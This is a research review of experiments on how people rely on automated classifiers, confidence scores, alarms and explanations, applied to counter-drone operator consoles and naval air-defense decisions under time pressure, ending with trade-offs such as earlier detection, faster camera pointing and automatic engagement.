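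Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared these kinds of statement in an experiment with 60 university students. To simulate flying a swarm of drones, the students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target. They also had to report whether any of four photographs from the drones showed a person, who counted as a threat. They could see only one task at a time, so they lost steering points when they checked the photographs. An automated detector gave a "Danger" alert when it recognized a person and was otherwise silent. Each student did 50 ten-second trials with a weak detector and 50 with a strong one, and 30% of the trials contained a threat.

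The same detector can have five quite different percentages attached to it.

| Figure | Meaning | Weak detector | Strong detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | Share of all trials in which the detector was right | 74% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alerts with a real threat | 54% | 78% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of silences with no threat | 92% | 97% |
| Hit rate | Share of threats that set off an alert | 87% | 93% |
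| Correct rejection rate | Share of threat-free trials in which it stayed silent | 69% | 89% |

A third of the students learned the overall success rate, a third the two predictive values, and a third the hit and correct rejection rates. The figures mainly affected what students did when the detector was silent. With the weak detector, students accepted silence without checking the photographs 84% of the time if they knew the predictive values, 47% if they knew the overall success rate, and 38% if they knew the hit and correct rejection rates.

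Students who checked less had more time to steer. With the weak detector, the group shown hit and correct rejection rates averaged 9.9 points out of 15, compared with 10.6 for the group shown the overall success rate and 11.0 for the group shown the predictive values. Du and colleagues advise designers not to present hit and correct rejection rates directly.

Knowing the predictive values didn't make students better at finding threats. With the weak detector, all three groups were right in 84% to 86% of trials and took 2.3 to 2.6 seconds to detect a threat, with no significant differences between them. Their trust ratings didn't differ significantly either, so a survey would have missed the large change in behavior.

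Du and colleagues consider the 84% rate appropriate because it is close to 92%, the share of silences that were correct. But matching the two percentages isn't the best policy. If all silences look alike, a student should accept them all or check them all, whichever gives the better result on average. A person was present during two of the weak detector's 26 silences. Students in this game lost at most five points for missing a threat, but a commander protecting a barracks might want operators to check all 26.

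To work out what an alert meant, students shown the hit rate had to guess how common threats were, because the researchers did not tell them. Attacks on most real sites are far rarer than 30%, which makes the hit rate even more misleading. Du and colleagues also suggest testing counts, since earlier studies found that people reason more accurately with counts than with percentages. For example, a console could show that 16 of the last 100 tracks at the site with the same label and score were drones.

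### Reliability displays for friend-or-foe decisions

In the Canadian combat identification study, participants made better use of an aid that reported "friend" or "unknown" when they knew how reliable it was. Heather Neyedli, Justin Hollands and Greg Jamieson followed up in 2011 by comparing four displays of the aid's predictive value. According to Du and colleagues, each display was either a pie chart or a random mesh, and was either integrated with the aid's other information or separate from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately and were better at telling friends from enemies with the mesh and with the integrated displays.

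The improvement in telling friends from enemies is a little surprising, because knowing an aid's reliability should mainly change how readily a person says "hostile". Participants may have seen more of the target when they didn't have to look elsewhere for the reliability figure. If so, that would be a reason for consoles to show the score beside the track, as Doroftei and colleagues' evaluators also preferred.

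Other experiments that Du and colleagues review had mixed results. In a 2016 experiment, participants who supervised four simulated drones did better when they knew how often the target recognition software was right overall. In 2004, researchers found no clear benefit from telling participants the automation's rough hit rate, which is the share of faults it caught. Both results fit the Michigan findings. But in a 2017 experiment with simulated sonar, rings showing the probability that a target was present did not improve people's ability to tell targets from noise, so even showing the right probability may not help.

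### Alarms with several levels

A console can show confidence as levels, such as "caution" and "warning", instead of as a number. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested this approach with 44 master's students in a simulated chemical plant. The students had five seconds to decide whether to act on each alert about a faulty container, while also doing arithmetic for another task. They had no other information about the container.

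All three alarm systems were equally good at detecting faults, and each gave 68 alerts in 100 trials. The two-stage system had one kind of alarm, which was right 43% of the time. The three-stage system split these alerts into alarms that were right 88% of the time and warnings that were right 29% of the time. The four-stage system split the warnings into amber ones that were right half the time and yellow ones that were right 18% of the time.

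| System | Alerts that participants acted on | Unnecessary actions (estimate) | Missed faults (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 38 of 68 alarms | 22 | 14 |
| Three stages | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 52 warnings | 10 | 12 |
| Four stages | 16 of 16 alarms, 12 of 18 amber warnings, 1 of 34 yellow warnings | 9 | 10 |

The estimates combine the response counts with the share of real faults at each level. Both graded systems significantly reduced unnecessary actions. The apparent fall in missed faults was not significant, but about 15 people per group may have been too few to detect a modest improvement. The reduction in unnecessary actions is good evidence that people can use graded confidence to discount weak alerts.

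But discounting weak alerts isn't always wise. Participants were right to ignore the yellow warnings because they lost two points for either kind of error, which made acting worthwhile only when a fault was more likely than not. If a miss were 20 times as harmful as a needless response, as in the earlier jammer example, acting would be worthwhile even if the chance of a drone were only about 5%. An operator who treated "possible drone" as these students treated yellow warnings could then let an attacker through despite the alert.

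Participants may also have simplified the four-stage system by treating amber as red and yellow as green. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) therefore added a conservative two-stage alarm, which needs stronger evidence before it sounds. Like the four-stage system, it helped participants tell real faults from false alerts better than an easily triggered two-stage alarm did. Participants also missed the fewest faults with the conservative alarm, even though the alarm itself missed more, probably because they believed its alerts and acted on them.

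Christopher Wickens and Angela Colcombe reached a different conclusion about thresholds in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*. Student pilots did a tracking task while an alert helped them watch for conflicts with other aircraft. Alerts with three levels worked no better than alerts with two. More false alerts made the pilots less likely to comply but improved their tracking, and the researchers judged that alerts prone to misses harmed performance. The pilots could probably check alerts against the traffic display, while the chemical plant participants could only accept or reject them. A low alarm threshold may therefore make more sense where the operator has a camera to check alerts.

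### Numbers, bars and blurred icons

A designer can also build uncertainty into the icon. In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (2002), Richard Finger and Ann Bisantz degraded icons by blurring or blending them to show the degree of uncertainty about whether a radar contact was hostile or friendly. After confirming that people could rank the icons by uncertainty, they had participants identify contacts on a simulated radar screen. Some saw the degraded icons alone, some saw them with probabilities, and others saw ordinary icons with probabilities. Participants who saw only the degraded icons did better than the other groups on some measures and equally well on the rest.

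A review by DST Group, Australia's defense research agency, reports that adding written confidence to an uncertainty symbol worsened target identification, possibly because of information overload. The review seems to describe the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The result suggests that an operator can work without the number, but degraded icons could cause confusion on a counter-drone console. Some consoles already fade a track's color as its data gets older, so an operator might mistake an uncertain identity for an out-of-date position. It is also unclear how a blend of "friend" and "hostile" would show "neutral", or separate "pending" from "unknown".

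A later series of experiments, *Displaying uncertainty*, found few differences in performance between formats, but people did better when the display was more specific. This suggests that a badge with only two or three levels is a poor choice, at least when the operator has time to read a more detailed display. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* notes, however, that many people struggle to interpret percentages, and that in one earlier study percentages had little effect on reliance when users also knew the model's accuracy.

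In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 students looked for enemy targets in simulated radar images that appeared for one second. An aid then displayed its calibrated confidence that a target was present (75%, 50% or 25%) as a number on a colored bar. For comparison, the students also judged images without the aid.

Participants used the score. With clear images, they reported a target in about 18 of 24 images scored 75%, but in only 8 of 24 images scored 25%. They also reported a target in 63% of the empty images scored 75%, compared with 36% of empty images when they had no aid. Spain and Bliss think the additional false alarms resemble automation bias.

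Part of this increase is reasonable, because a person should need less evidence to report a target when one is probably there. Only six of the 24 images with a score of 75% were empty, so a 63% false alarm rate meant about four false alarms. The 18 empty images with a score of 25% produced nearly five. An evaluator who looked only at false alarm rates could mistake a sensible response to a good score for over-reliance.

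When the images were poor, the aid's reputation also affected participants' answers. At a score of 75%, they reported a target in about 20 of 24 images if told the aid was highly advanced, and in about 18 if told it was obsolete. The West Point cadets similarly gave more weight to advice that Kahn and colleagues described as well tested. A manufacturer's claims may therefore affect operators most when the camera picture is too poor for them to check the label.

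### When the score is miscalibrated

The confidence scores in Spain and Bliss's experiment were accurate enough to justify people's reliance on them. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for scores that are not. Two hundred online participants watched colored dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which color was most common, with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each color had the same number of dots, so the score was the only useful clue.

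The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but each group saw different confidence scores. The scores were reasonable in one group, too high in another, too low in a third, and reversed in the fourth, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| The AI's scores | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
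| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Inflated scores misled participants less over time. Participants accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials, compared with 48% for the standard AI, but only 19% in the last ten. Reversed scores were much harder to learn, and 44% of the participants who saw them never got well above chance.

Operators would probably learn more slowly than the participants in this experiment. Right and wrong answers had such different scores that someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, and participants saw 50 outcomes in about nine minutes. A counter-drone operator may never learn what a dismissed track was. A software update could also change how scores relate to accuracy, and the correction that experienced operators had learned would then no longer work. Manufacturers should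 therefore calibrate the scores instead of counting on operators to compensate.

A wrong score can also change how sure people feel about their own judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that participants' self-confidence moved toward the AI's displayed confidence. This shift can help someone who is overconfident and more confident than the AI, but it can make others' self-assessments worse. When the AI acted as a peer, participants whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly tended to make worse final decisions with it (a correlation of −0.43). When a supervisor asks how sure an operator is, the answer may therefore reflect the console's score.

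Other studies found different effects. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displayed confidence helped users follow the AI when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer, and the quality of the AI's explanation mattered more. People may use a score mainly when they have little else to go on, as with the dots, but no one has tested this directly across these tasks.

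### Do explanations reduce over-reliance?

An explanation could help an operator catch a wrong label by showing what the software relied on. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a related task in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. Their software detects cyberattacks on a drone's network rather than classifying drones, but its users also have to decide whether to accept its output.

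Fifty-seven people with experience of AI audited the same 20 alerts, without the time pressure of a live attack. The software was right about 14 and wrong about six. The researchers gave some wrong verdicts high confidence scores and some right ones low scores. One group saw no explanation, another had a dashboard of charts and analyses, and the third could question a chatbot about the same evidence.

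| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Started wrong and switched to correct advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Started right and resisted wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decision correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations raised people's accuracy but made them much worse at resisting wrong advice. Both can happen because the software was right on 70% of the alerts, so agreeing with it more often usually led to the right answer. Agreeing more often would do harm on the difficult tracks where a classifier is most often wrong.

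The chatbot may not be worse than the dashboard, because with 19 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the gap between 29% and 11% could be due to chance. The fall from 57% to 11% is unlikely to be. The experiment can't show how much harm the misleading scores did, because no group received accurate ones.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, examined something closer to a fused sensor display. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and written specifications. Some participants saw only the AI's combined assessment, while others also saw its separate assessment from each source. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed.

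People followed the AI more when shown that the sources agreed, whether the AI was right or wrong, but showing them that the sources disagreed did not change their decisions. On a console, agreement between independent sensors is usually good evidence, so following the AI more would often be sensible. The lack of response to disagreement is more worrying. An operator has good reason to check when the radar indicates a drone and the camera indicates a bird, but this experiment suggests that displaying the conflict may not be enough to prompt a check. Mishra and colleagues propose explaining the conflict and stating what it means for the system's reliability.

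*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Removing the explanation would not remove over-reliance, because a label alone can also mislead people. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw only the AI's label made wrong decisions on 66% of the questions where the label was wrong, and online participants did so on about 76%. People without AI suggestions were wrong significantly less often on those questions.

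Some kinds of explanation seem to help. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites earlier work in which showing where and why an AI might fail improved reliance more than general accounts of its reasoning. In *Engaging with AI*, questions from the software made users more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones. On a console, "camera view blocked, check for rotors" may be more useful than a fluent paragraph about why the track is a drone. But the check takes time, and none of these experiments measured how useful such a check is when an object might arrive within a minute.

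### Whether better-matched trust improved decisions

A useful comparison is a person who follows the aid every time. In Spain and Bliss's task, that person would report a target in every image the aid scored 75%.

| Experiment | Accuracy of always following the aid | Accuracy of people using it |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, weak detector | 74% | 84–86% |
| Du and colleagues, strong detector | 90% | 90–91% |
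| Spain and Bliss, clear images scored 75% | 75% | about 70% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, dashboard | 70% | 74% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, chatbot | 70% | 71% |

People added the most to the aid's performance when it was weak and they could check the evidence themselves, as the Michigan students could with the photographs. They added almost nothing to the strong detector's performance, much as Meyer and Kuchar's calculations would predict. Spain and Bliss's participants used the score roughly as they should have, but would have made slightly fewer errors by following it completely.

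People can also lose a lot of accuracy by rejecting advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37% of questions correctly on their own and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation left accuracy at 49%, while participants' confidence rose during the task. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have scored much higher by accepting every answer.

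The best evidence that decisions can improve when trust better matches a system's reliability comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped the pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only the system's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence continually updated as conditions changed.

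Pilots shown updated confidence estimated the system's accuracy more precisely than those shown a fixed average. They also had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This suggests that a confidence score should change as the evidence about a track changes, but it doesn't show that a fixed score is better than none.

In an earlier icing experiment by Sarter and colleagues, accurate information helped pilots whether the display described the aircraft's condition or told them what to do. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than they did with no aid, especially when the display gave commands. For a counter-drone console, this favors showing "probable drone, camera degraded" over "engage", since an operator can compare a description with the camera image.

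The aircraft's behavior also soon showed the icing pilots whether their first response had worked, whereas a counter-drone operator often gets no such feedback.

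## Studies of air-defense decisions under time pressure

Checking a score, opening a camera view and reading an explanation all take time, and a counter-drone operator may not have much. Suppose a radar detects a drone 3 km from a base, the drone flies straight in at 30 m/s, and the defenders must engage it before it is 1 km away. It covers those 2 km in about 67 seconds. If the software needs 5 seconds to form a track and the operator needs 15 to get a camera on it, 47 seconds remain for judging the track and getting permission to act:

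time for judgment and permission = (detection distance − engagement distance) / speed − tracking time − camera time

At 60 m/s, the operator has 13 seconds left. Doubling the speed cuts the operator's time by almost three-quarters because the tracking and camera steps take as long as before.

These inputs are illustrative, but the speeds are realistic. DJI lists a top speed of 21 m/s for its Mavic 3 quadcopter, and press reports usually give the Shahed-136 attack drone a speed of about 185 km/h, or 51 m/s.

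| Drone speed | Time to fly from 3 km to 1 km | Time left for judgment and permission |
|---|---|---|
| 21 m/s (Mavic 3, top speed) | 95 s | 75 s |
| 30 m/s | 67 s | 47 s |
| 51 m/s (Shahed-136) | 39 s | 19 s |
| 60 m/s | 33 s | 13 s |

The detection distance is less certain. Radar makers advertise detection ranges of about 1 km to several kilometers for small drones, and hills or buildings can shorten them. A radar that first detected the drone at 1 km would leave no time.

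The operator can also have less time than this budget allows. If an interceptor takes 10 seconds to reach the drone, the operator has 10 seconds less to decide. A 30-second call to a superior would leave 17 seconds for judgment if the drone flew at 30 m/s, and would outlast the whole budget at 60 m/s. If ten drones arrived together at 30 m/s, one operator would have less than 5 seconds for each.

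### The cues that air-defense officers use

Doroftei and colleagues publish no measured decision times for counter-drone operators. The best evidence on how people judge aircraft under time pressure comes from warships. The US Navy began its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program after the USS Stark failed to stop an attacking aircraft in 1987 and the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988. Because the two crews had made opposite mistakes, the Navy couldn't solve the problem just by making officers more cautious or more willing to fire.

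Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, estimate that an officer with complete data on an aircraft would use about twelve variables to judge its identity and intent. Two or three are seldom enough. Officers generally don't consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat and are more suspicious of one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between. An aircraft may slow down at low altitude to get better targeting information or for some harmless reason.

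The crew can get some of the evidence by warning the aircraft by radio, changing the ship's course or illuminating the aircraft with radar, then watching how the pilot responds. But a pilot who ignores a radio warning may be attacking, trying to harass the ship, or flying without a radio that can receive it.

Liebhaber and Feher (2002), in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarize later studies of Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years' experience in air defense at sea. The researchers identified 18 cues, of which participants typically used between 6 and 13. They weighted each cue by how often participants used it and how early. The top six, in order, were:

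1. where the aircraft came from
2. its IFF response
3. intelligence reports
4. its altitude
5. how close it was to a commercial air route
6. its radar emissions

Speed, course and distance from the ship were all on the longer list but not among the top six.

Most of the top six cues are weak or missing for a small drone. A quadcopter launched from a nearby field has no informative country of origin, usually carries no IFF equipment, and flies low whether it is hostile or not. Air routes don't help much either, although a list of authorized drone flights could serve a similar purpose. Speed could even mislead an officer with naval experience, because a drone at 30 m/s is flying at only about 58 knots. In the researchers' model of threat ratings, which run from 1 to 7, a speed of 500 knots near a coast adds 1.8 points and 250 knots adds only 0.2.

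A counter-drone operator therefore has fewer independent facts than a naval officer for checking the software's label. The operator has to rely on the camera for much of the checking that a naval officer does with origin, IFF and air routes.

### First impressions and conflicting data

The Navy participants first formed an idea of what the aircraft was, such as a commercial airliner, rather than simply adding up the evidence. This idea brought to mind what Liebhaber and Feher call a template: a set of cues to check, the values to expect and a starting threat rating. Participants checked the cues in a fairly fixed order and raised the rating when the aircraft didn't behave as expected. In the researchers' model, a person stops after the first six cues unless one of them is surprising.

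This saves time but makes the first guess very influential. Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that participants switched templates when the data conflicted with them. In about 36% of the cases with unexpected data, participants offered an explanation that made the data fit, such as another cause for the reading or a plausible reason for the pilot's behavior. They could still change the threat rating, and one surprising value among the top six cues was often enough to make them do so, whatever the overall pattern. An officer might therefore become more worried about an "airliner" without asking whether it was one.

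Explaining away odd data is often reasonable. Where airliners are common and attackers are rare, an aircraft at an unusual altitude that otherwise looks like an airliner is probably an airliner. Explaining away the data becomes a mistake when several independent facts suggest an attacker and the officer explains each of them separately.

Earlier tests in the Navy program found a similar problem. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced teams sometimes kept their first threat assessment for a whole scenario despite new information. The teams also judged aircraft by old intelligence or by what similar aircraft had done.

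Other errors came from memory. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or credited one track with another's actions. A counter-drone operator could similarly read a correct label and apply it to the wrong drone, and better calibrated trust in the classifier wouldn't prevent that mistake.

On a counter-drone console, the classifier's label could supply the operator's first impression. An operator who sees the label "bird" may interpret a straight path as gliding and a hover as a bird holding its position against the wind. No one has tested this on counter-drone operators, but it follows from the Navy findings. If the effect holds for them, a wrong first label would be harder to correct than a missing one.

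To counter these habits, Liebhaber and Feher propose a window that lists all the cues, with bars showing how much each one raises or lowers the threat rating. The window would also show the rating's history and any earlier track numbers. They recommend the words "high", "medium" and "low" for the rating, because air-defense officers said that a number suggests more precision than a threat judgment has. This recommendation reflects a preference rather than a measured benefit, and the experiments in *Displaying uncertainty* favored more specific formats. Still, the case for words is stronger for a threat rating than for a classification score, because a rating of 5.3 lacks the definite meaning of a calibrated "drone, 92%".

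The researchers also wrote a program that rates threats by the same rules. Its ratings correlated with those of 17 experienced participants at 0.71, which is within the range of variation among the participants themselves. The reported significance level implies that the comparison used only about ten ratings. The comparison also measured the program's agreement with people rather than its accuracy, and a program that imitates experts will reproduce any errors they share.

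### The Navy's display and team-training experiments

Morrison and colleagues based a display on how officers already worked. In the program's analysis of how commanders assessed situations, 87% of information exchanges involved matching events to ones the commanders had seen before, and 12% involved building a story to explain unfamiliar events. When choosing what to do, commanders recognized a suitable tactic from the rules of engagement 94% of the time.

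The display therefore showed each track's history, the weapon ranges and the planned responses, so that officers didn't have to remember them. Another panel set out the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions it required.

Eight expert teams tested an early version of the new display in a simulator. Each team ran two crowded, ambiguous scenarios with the display and two without it. The researchers stopped each scenario at set times to ask which tracks mattered most, and compared the teams' answers with those of five independent experts.

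| Measure | Result with the new display |
|---|---|
| Critical tracks identified early and midway | Significantly more |
| Critical tracks identified late | No clear difference |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings and radar illumination | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
| Time samples in which officers were looking at the display | 66% |
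| Average rating for usefulness | 5.97 out of 7 |

The early gain is the most relevant to counter-drone work because an officer who spots a dangerous track sooner has more options. By late in the scenario, the dangerous tracks may have been obvious to everyone.

Morrison and colleagues report more defensive actions against real threats (hits, in signal detection terms) but not the rate of mistaken engagements (false alarms), so the experiment doesn't show that officers became better at telling threats from harmless aircraft. The number of warnings didn't change, which is some evidence that officers didn't become more aggressive in general. The researchers tested the display as a whole, so the improvement can't be credited to any one panel.

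One panel used colored squares to show how well a track fitted the pattern of a known threat, which makes it the closest thing in the display to a classifier's score. The officers did not like it or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it. The officers rated the evidence panel as a substantial help when data conflicted, provided they had time to read it. A counter-drone operator with 13 seconds left probably would not have time.

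The program's last experiment combined the display with team training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes a plan to compare eight six-person teams using ordinary equipment with eight that had both the display and the training. Every team would face four 30-minute scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. The training took about five and a half hours: two and a half on decision making, half an hour on teamwork, and two and a half of practice with structured debriefings.

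Johnston and colleagues say that the display and the training had each improved performance in earlier experiments, but they wrote before the results of combining them were available. The design would also have made those results hard to interpret. Five more teams had used the display without the training, but mainly to refine the procedure, so a better score for the combined group could have come from the display, the training, or just the extra day of instruction.

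The training did address a problem that counter-drone units may share. The rules of engagement told crews to verify that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. In the Gulf, a hostile aircraft could often fire before leaving that airspace. Instructors replayed these moments, paused them and had the team plan what to do next time. A counter-drone unit could similarly check in advance whether calling headquarters for permission takes longer than a drone takes to arrive.

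### Reliance on an aid under time pressure

None of the Navy experiments measured how time pressure affects people's use of automated advice. Other researchers have varied the time available, mostly with civilians. The West Point study also used two time limits, 10 and 7 seconds, but the difficulty of the pictures changed with them, so the study can't isolate the effect of time.

The most detailed results come from Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. In their second experiment, 316 online participants used sets of logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of the puzzles, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle, while others had to give their own answer first. Half worked with a timer that suggested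 a limit of 60 seconds per puzzle but didn't enforce it. Choosing the best medicine scored 1 and choosing a second-best one scored 0.5.

| | Average score, without and with timer | Seconds per puzzle, without and with timer | Flawed advice followed, without and with timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

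The timer made people who saw the AI's advice before answering much more likely to repeat its wrong or second-best answers. The increase was smaller and less certain among those who answered before seeing the advice.

Some of the extra reliance was sensible. Without a timer, unaided participants scored close to the AI's average of 0.70, but with one they fell to 0.51, so under time pressure the AI did much better than they did alone. Participants who received advice followed more bad advice under time pressure, but they scored higher than both the AI and the unaided group with or without a timer.

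An earlier experiment by the same group, with 159 participants, found no significant increase. Each participant alternated between periods with and without a timer, and those who had worked under pressure kept working quickly after the timer disappeared. If operators do the same, habits from hectic exercises may persist on quiet nights when they have time to check.

Time pressure can also reduce reliance on AI advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which people gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. Less time for the first look had no consistent effect on reliance, but less time to revise usually reduced it. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathology experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the share of tumor cells in tissue images. Their average reliance was slightly higher with time pressure (0.55) than without it (0.49),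 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully).

Most of these results could be explained by people in a hurry tending to keep the first answer they have. Reliance would then rise when the software's answer comes first, and might fall when people form their own answer first and have little time to reconsider. Swaroop and colleagues suggest a version of this, based on earlier research which found that people start from an initial value and stop adjusting sooner under pressure. The Navy participants' attachment to their templates looks similar, although those studies didn't vary the time available.

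In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task. Time pressure made them depend more on the automated aid, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not. Participants with plenty of time tended to overrule even the reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), found that time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find, presumably because people needed the aid less.

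A good classifier does not justify rushing operators. A system that is reliable on average may be unreliable against a new drone, and an operator who has learned to accept every label quickly won't notice the drop in reliability.

Explaining automated advice doesn't seem to fully offset the effects of time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), participants had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display helped at both time limits but didn't make up for the lost time.

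In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 Belgian cadets and officers acted as drone pilots and decided whether to attack, with 15 or 4 seconds per decision. This is the only one of these experiments in which military participants made attack decisions, and its measure differs slightly from the others. Participants attacked in 96% of the trials where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60% of those that set a military gain against harm to civilians or infrastructure. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the time limit or the AI on these choices.

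On a scale from −100 to 100, participants' average rating of how responsible they felt fell from 75 without the AI to 69 with it, and from 73 with the longer time limit to 71 with the shorter one. The paper presents the second result as support for the idea that time pressure leads to over-reliance. This goes too far because the paper doesn't report how often participants followed wrong advice, and a person can feel less responsible for a rushed decision without having deferred to the software.

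### Advice before or after the operator's own judgment

Asking for the operator's judgment first protects against some bad advice, but it takes longer. In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, participants solving logic puzzles under time pressure took 55 seconds per puzzle when they answered first and 41 when they saw the advice first. Average scores were about the same. The times in seconds don't apply to drone tracks, but the extra step lengthened decisions in the study by about a third.

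An operator with 47 seconds would probably have time to look at the camera image before seeing the label, but with 13 seconds there may be time for only one quick judgment, so the label should already be on the screen. A console could switch between these two displays automatically, based on the track's speed and distance. When there is enough time, it would first show "new track, check camera" and add the label a few seconds later. The operator's judgment still wouldn't be completely independent, because the operator would know that the software had found something worth showing.

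Whether advice comes before or after a person's own answer may also matter more for some people than for others. Swaroop and colleagues split participants by how often they had followed flawed advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the more reliant half scored 55% when advice came first and 70% when they answered first. The other half did about as well either way and were faster with the advice first. The analysis was exploratory, but people's tendency to over-rely was stable from the first half of the session to the second. A simulator could therefore identify operators who would benefit from answering first. A personality questionnaire probably couldn't, because the study found only weak links with personality.

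### Four ways to save time

Defenders can also change the budget itself. The table starts from the harder case, a drone at 60 m/s that leaves 13 seconds.

| Change | Effect on the illustrative 13 seconds | Main error risked |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic engagement under preset rules | The system needs none of it | Engaging a friendly or harmless aircraft that fits the rule |
| Approval by exception | The operator can use all of it to object | A wrong engagement because nobody objected in time |
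| Detection at 4 km instead of 3 km | 13 becomes 30 | More false alarms and less certain labels |
| Automatic camera pointing that takes 5 seconds instead of 15 | 13 becomes 23 | The camera follows the wrong track |
| Early warning to the base | No change, but a miss does less harm | People learn to ignore warnings |

The case for automatic engagement is strongest in a mass attack, when an operator would have only a few seconds per drone. Supporters can also argue that a person with so little time will mostly accept the classifier's label anyway, so requiring approval adds delay but little judgment. Meyer and Kuchar's calculations, in which a person adds little to a much better machine, are consistent with this argument.

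An operator may know something an engagement rule leaves out, for example that a friendly drone with a broken transponder is on its way home. An automatic system would engage that drone, and every other one like it, until someone changed the rule. It would also let through attackers that the people who wrote the rule hadn't foreseen. With such a system, people exercise their judgment when they write the rule, when they have time to think but can't see the track.

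With approval by exception, the system acts unless the operator stops it within a set time. This saves the seconds spent seeking permission and keeps a person involved, but, as with the operator-supervised weapons in US policy, an engagement can go ahead because the operator hesitates. The default should therefore depend on which error is worse. Acting without an objection may suit a jammer protecting a barracks, but it would be dangerous for missiles near an air route, because an operator busy with another track could allow an airliner to be shot down by doing nothing.

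Earlier detection gives the operator more time and leaves the decision with them. Each extra kilometer of range adds 33 seconds for a drone flying at 30 m/s and 17 seconds for one at 60 m/s. But a radar with a 4 km range covers 78% more ground than one with a 3 km range, so it will pick up about 78% more birds if they are spread evenly. The extra tracks will also be the faintest, and the camera may show only a dot. The operator will therefore use some of the added time to rule out birds. Extra sensors farther out could give a clearer picture than a more sensitive radar at the base, though someone has to install and guard them.

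Defenders can take reversible steps before anyone is sure what a track is. Pointing a camera at a track does little harm if it turns out to be a gull. Doroftei and colleagues also suggest ready-made messages for alerting other units, which could shorten the wait for permission. But a camera following one track can't look at another, so an attacker might send a decoy first.

Warning the base gives the operator no more time, but if people can take cover, a miss does less harm and the operator can demand stronger evidence before engaging. If a warning made a miss only 5 times as bad as a wrong engagement, instead of 20 times, the threshold in the earlier jammer example would rise from about 5% to about 17%. Too many false warnings would undo this benefit, because people would stop taking cover.

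Naval officers also use warnings to learn about the pilot, but a small drone usually can't receive or answer a radio call. Jamming stops affecting the radio link when the jammer is switched off, but it isn't a reliably reversible substitute for a warning because a drone that loses its link may crash into whatever is below.

Earlier detection and faster camera pointing are worth trying first because they help the operator whether the label is right or wrong. Together, the two changes in the table would leave the operator 40 seconds against the 60 m/s drone, nearly as much as the operator originally had against a 30 m/s drone. Against ten 60 m/s drones at once, the operator would still have only 4 seconds for each, which makes some form of automatic engagement or approval by exception hard to avoid.

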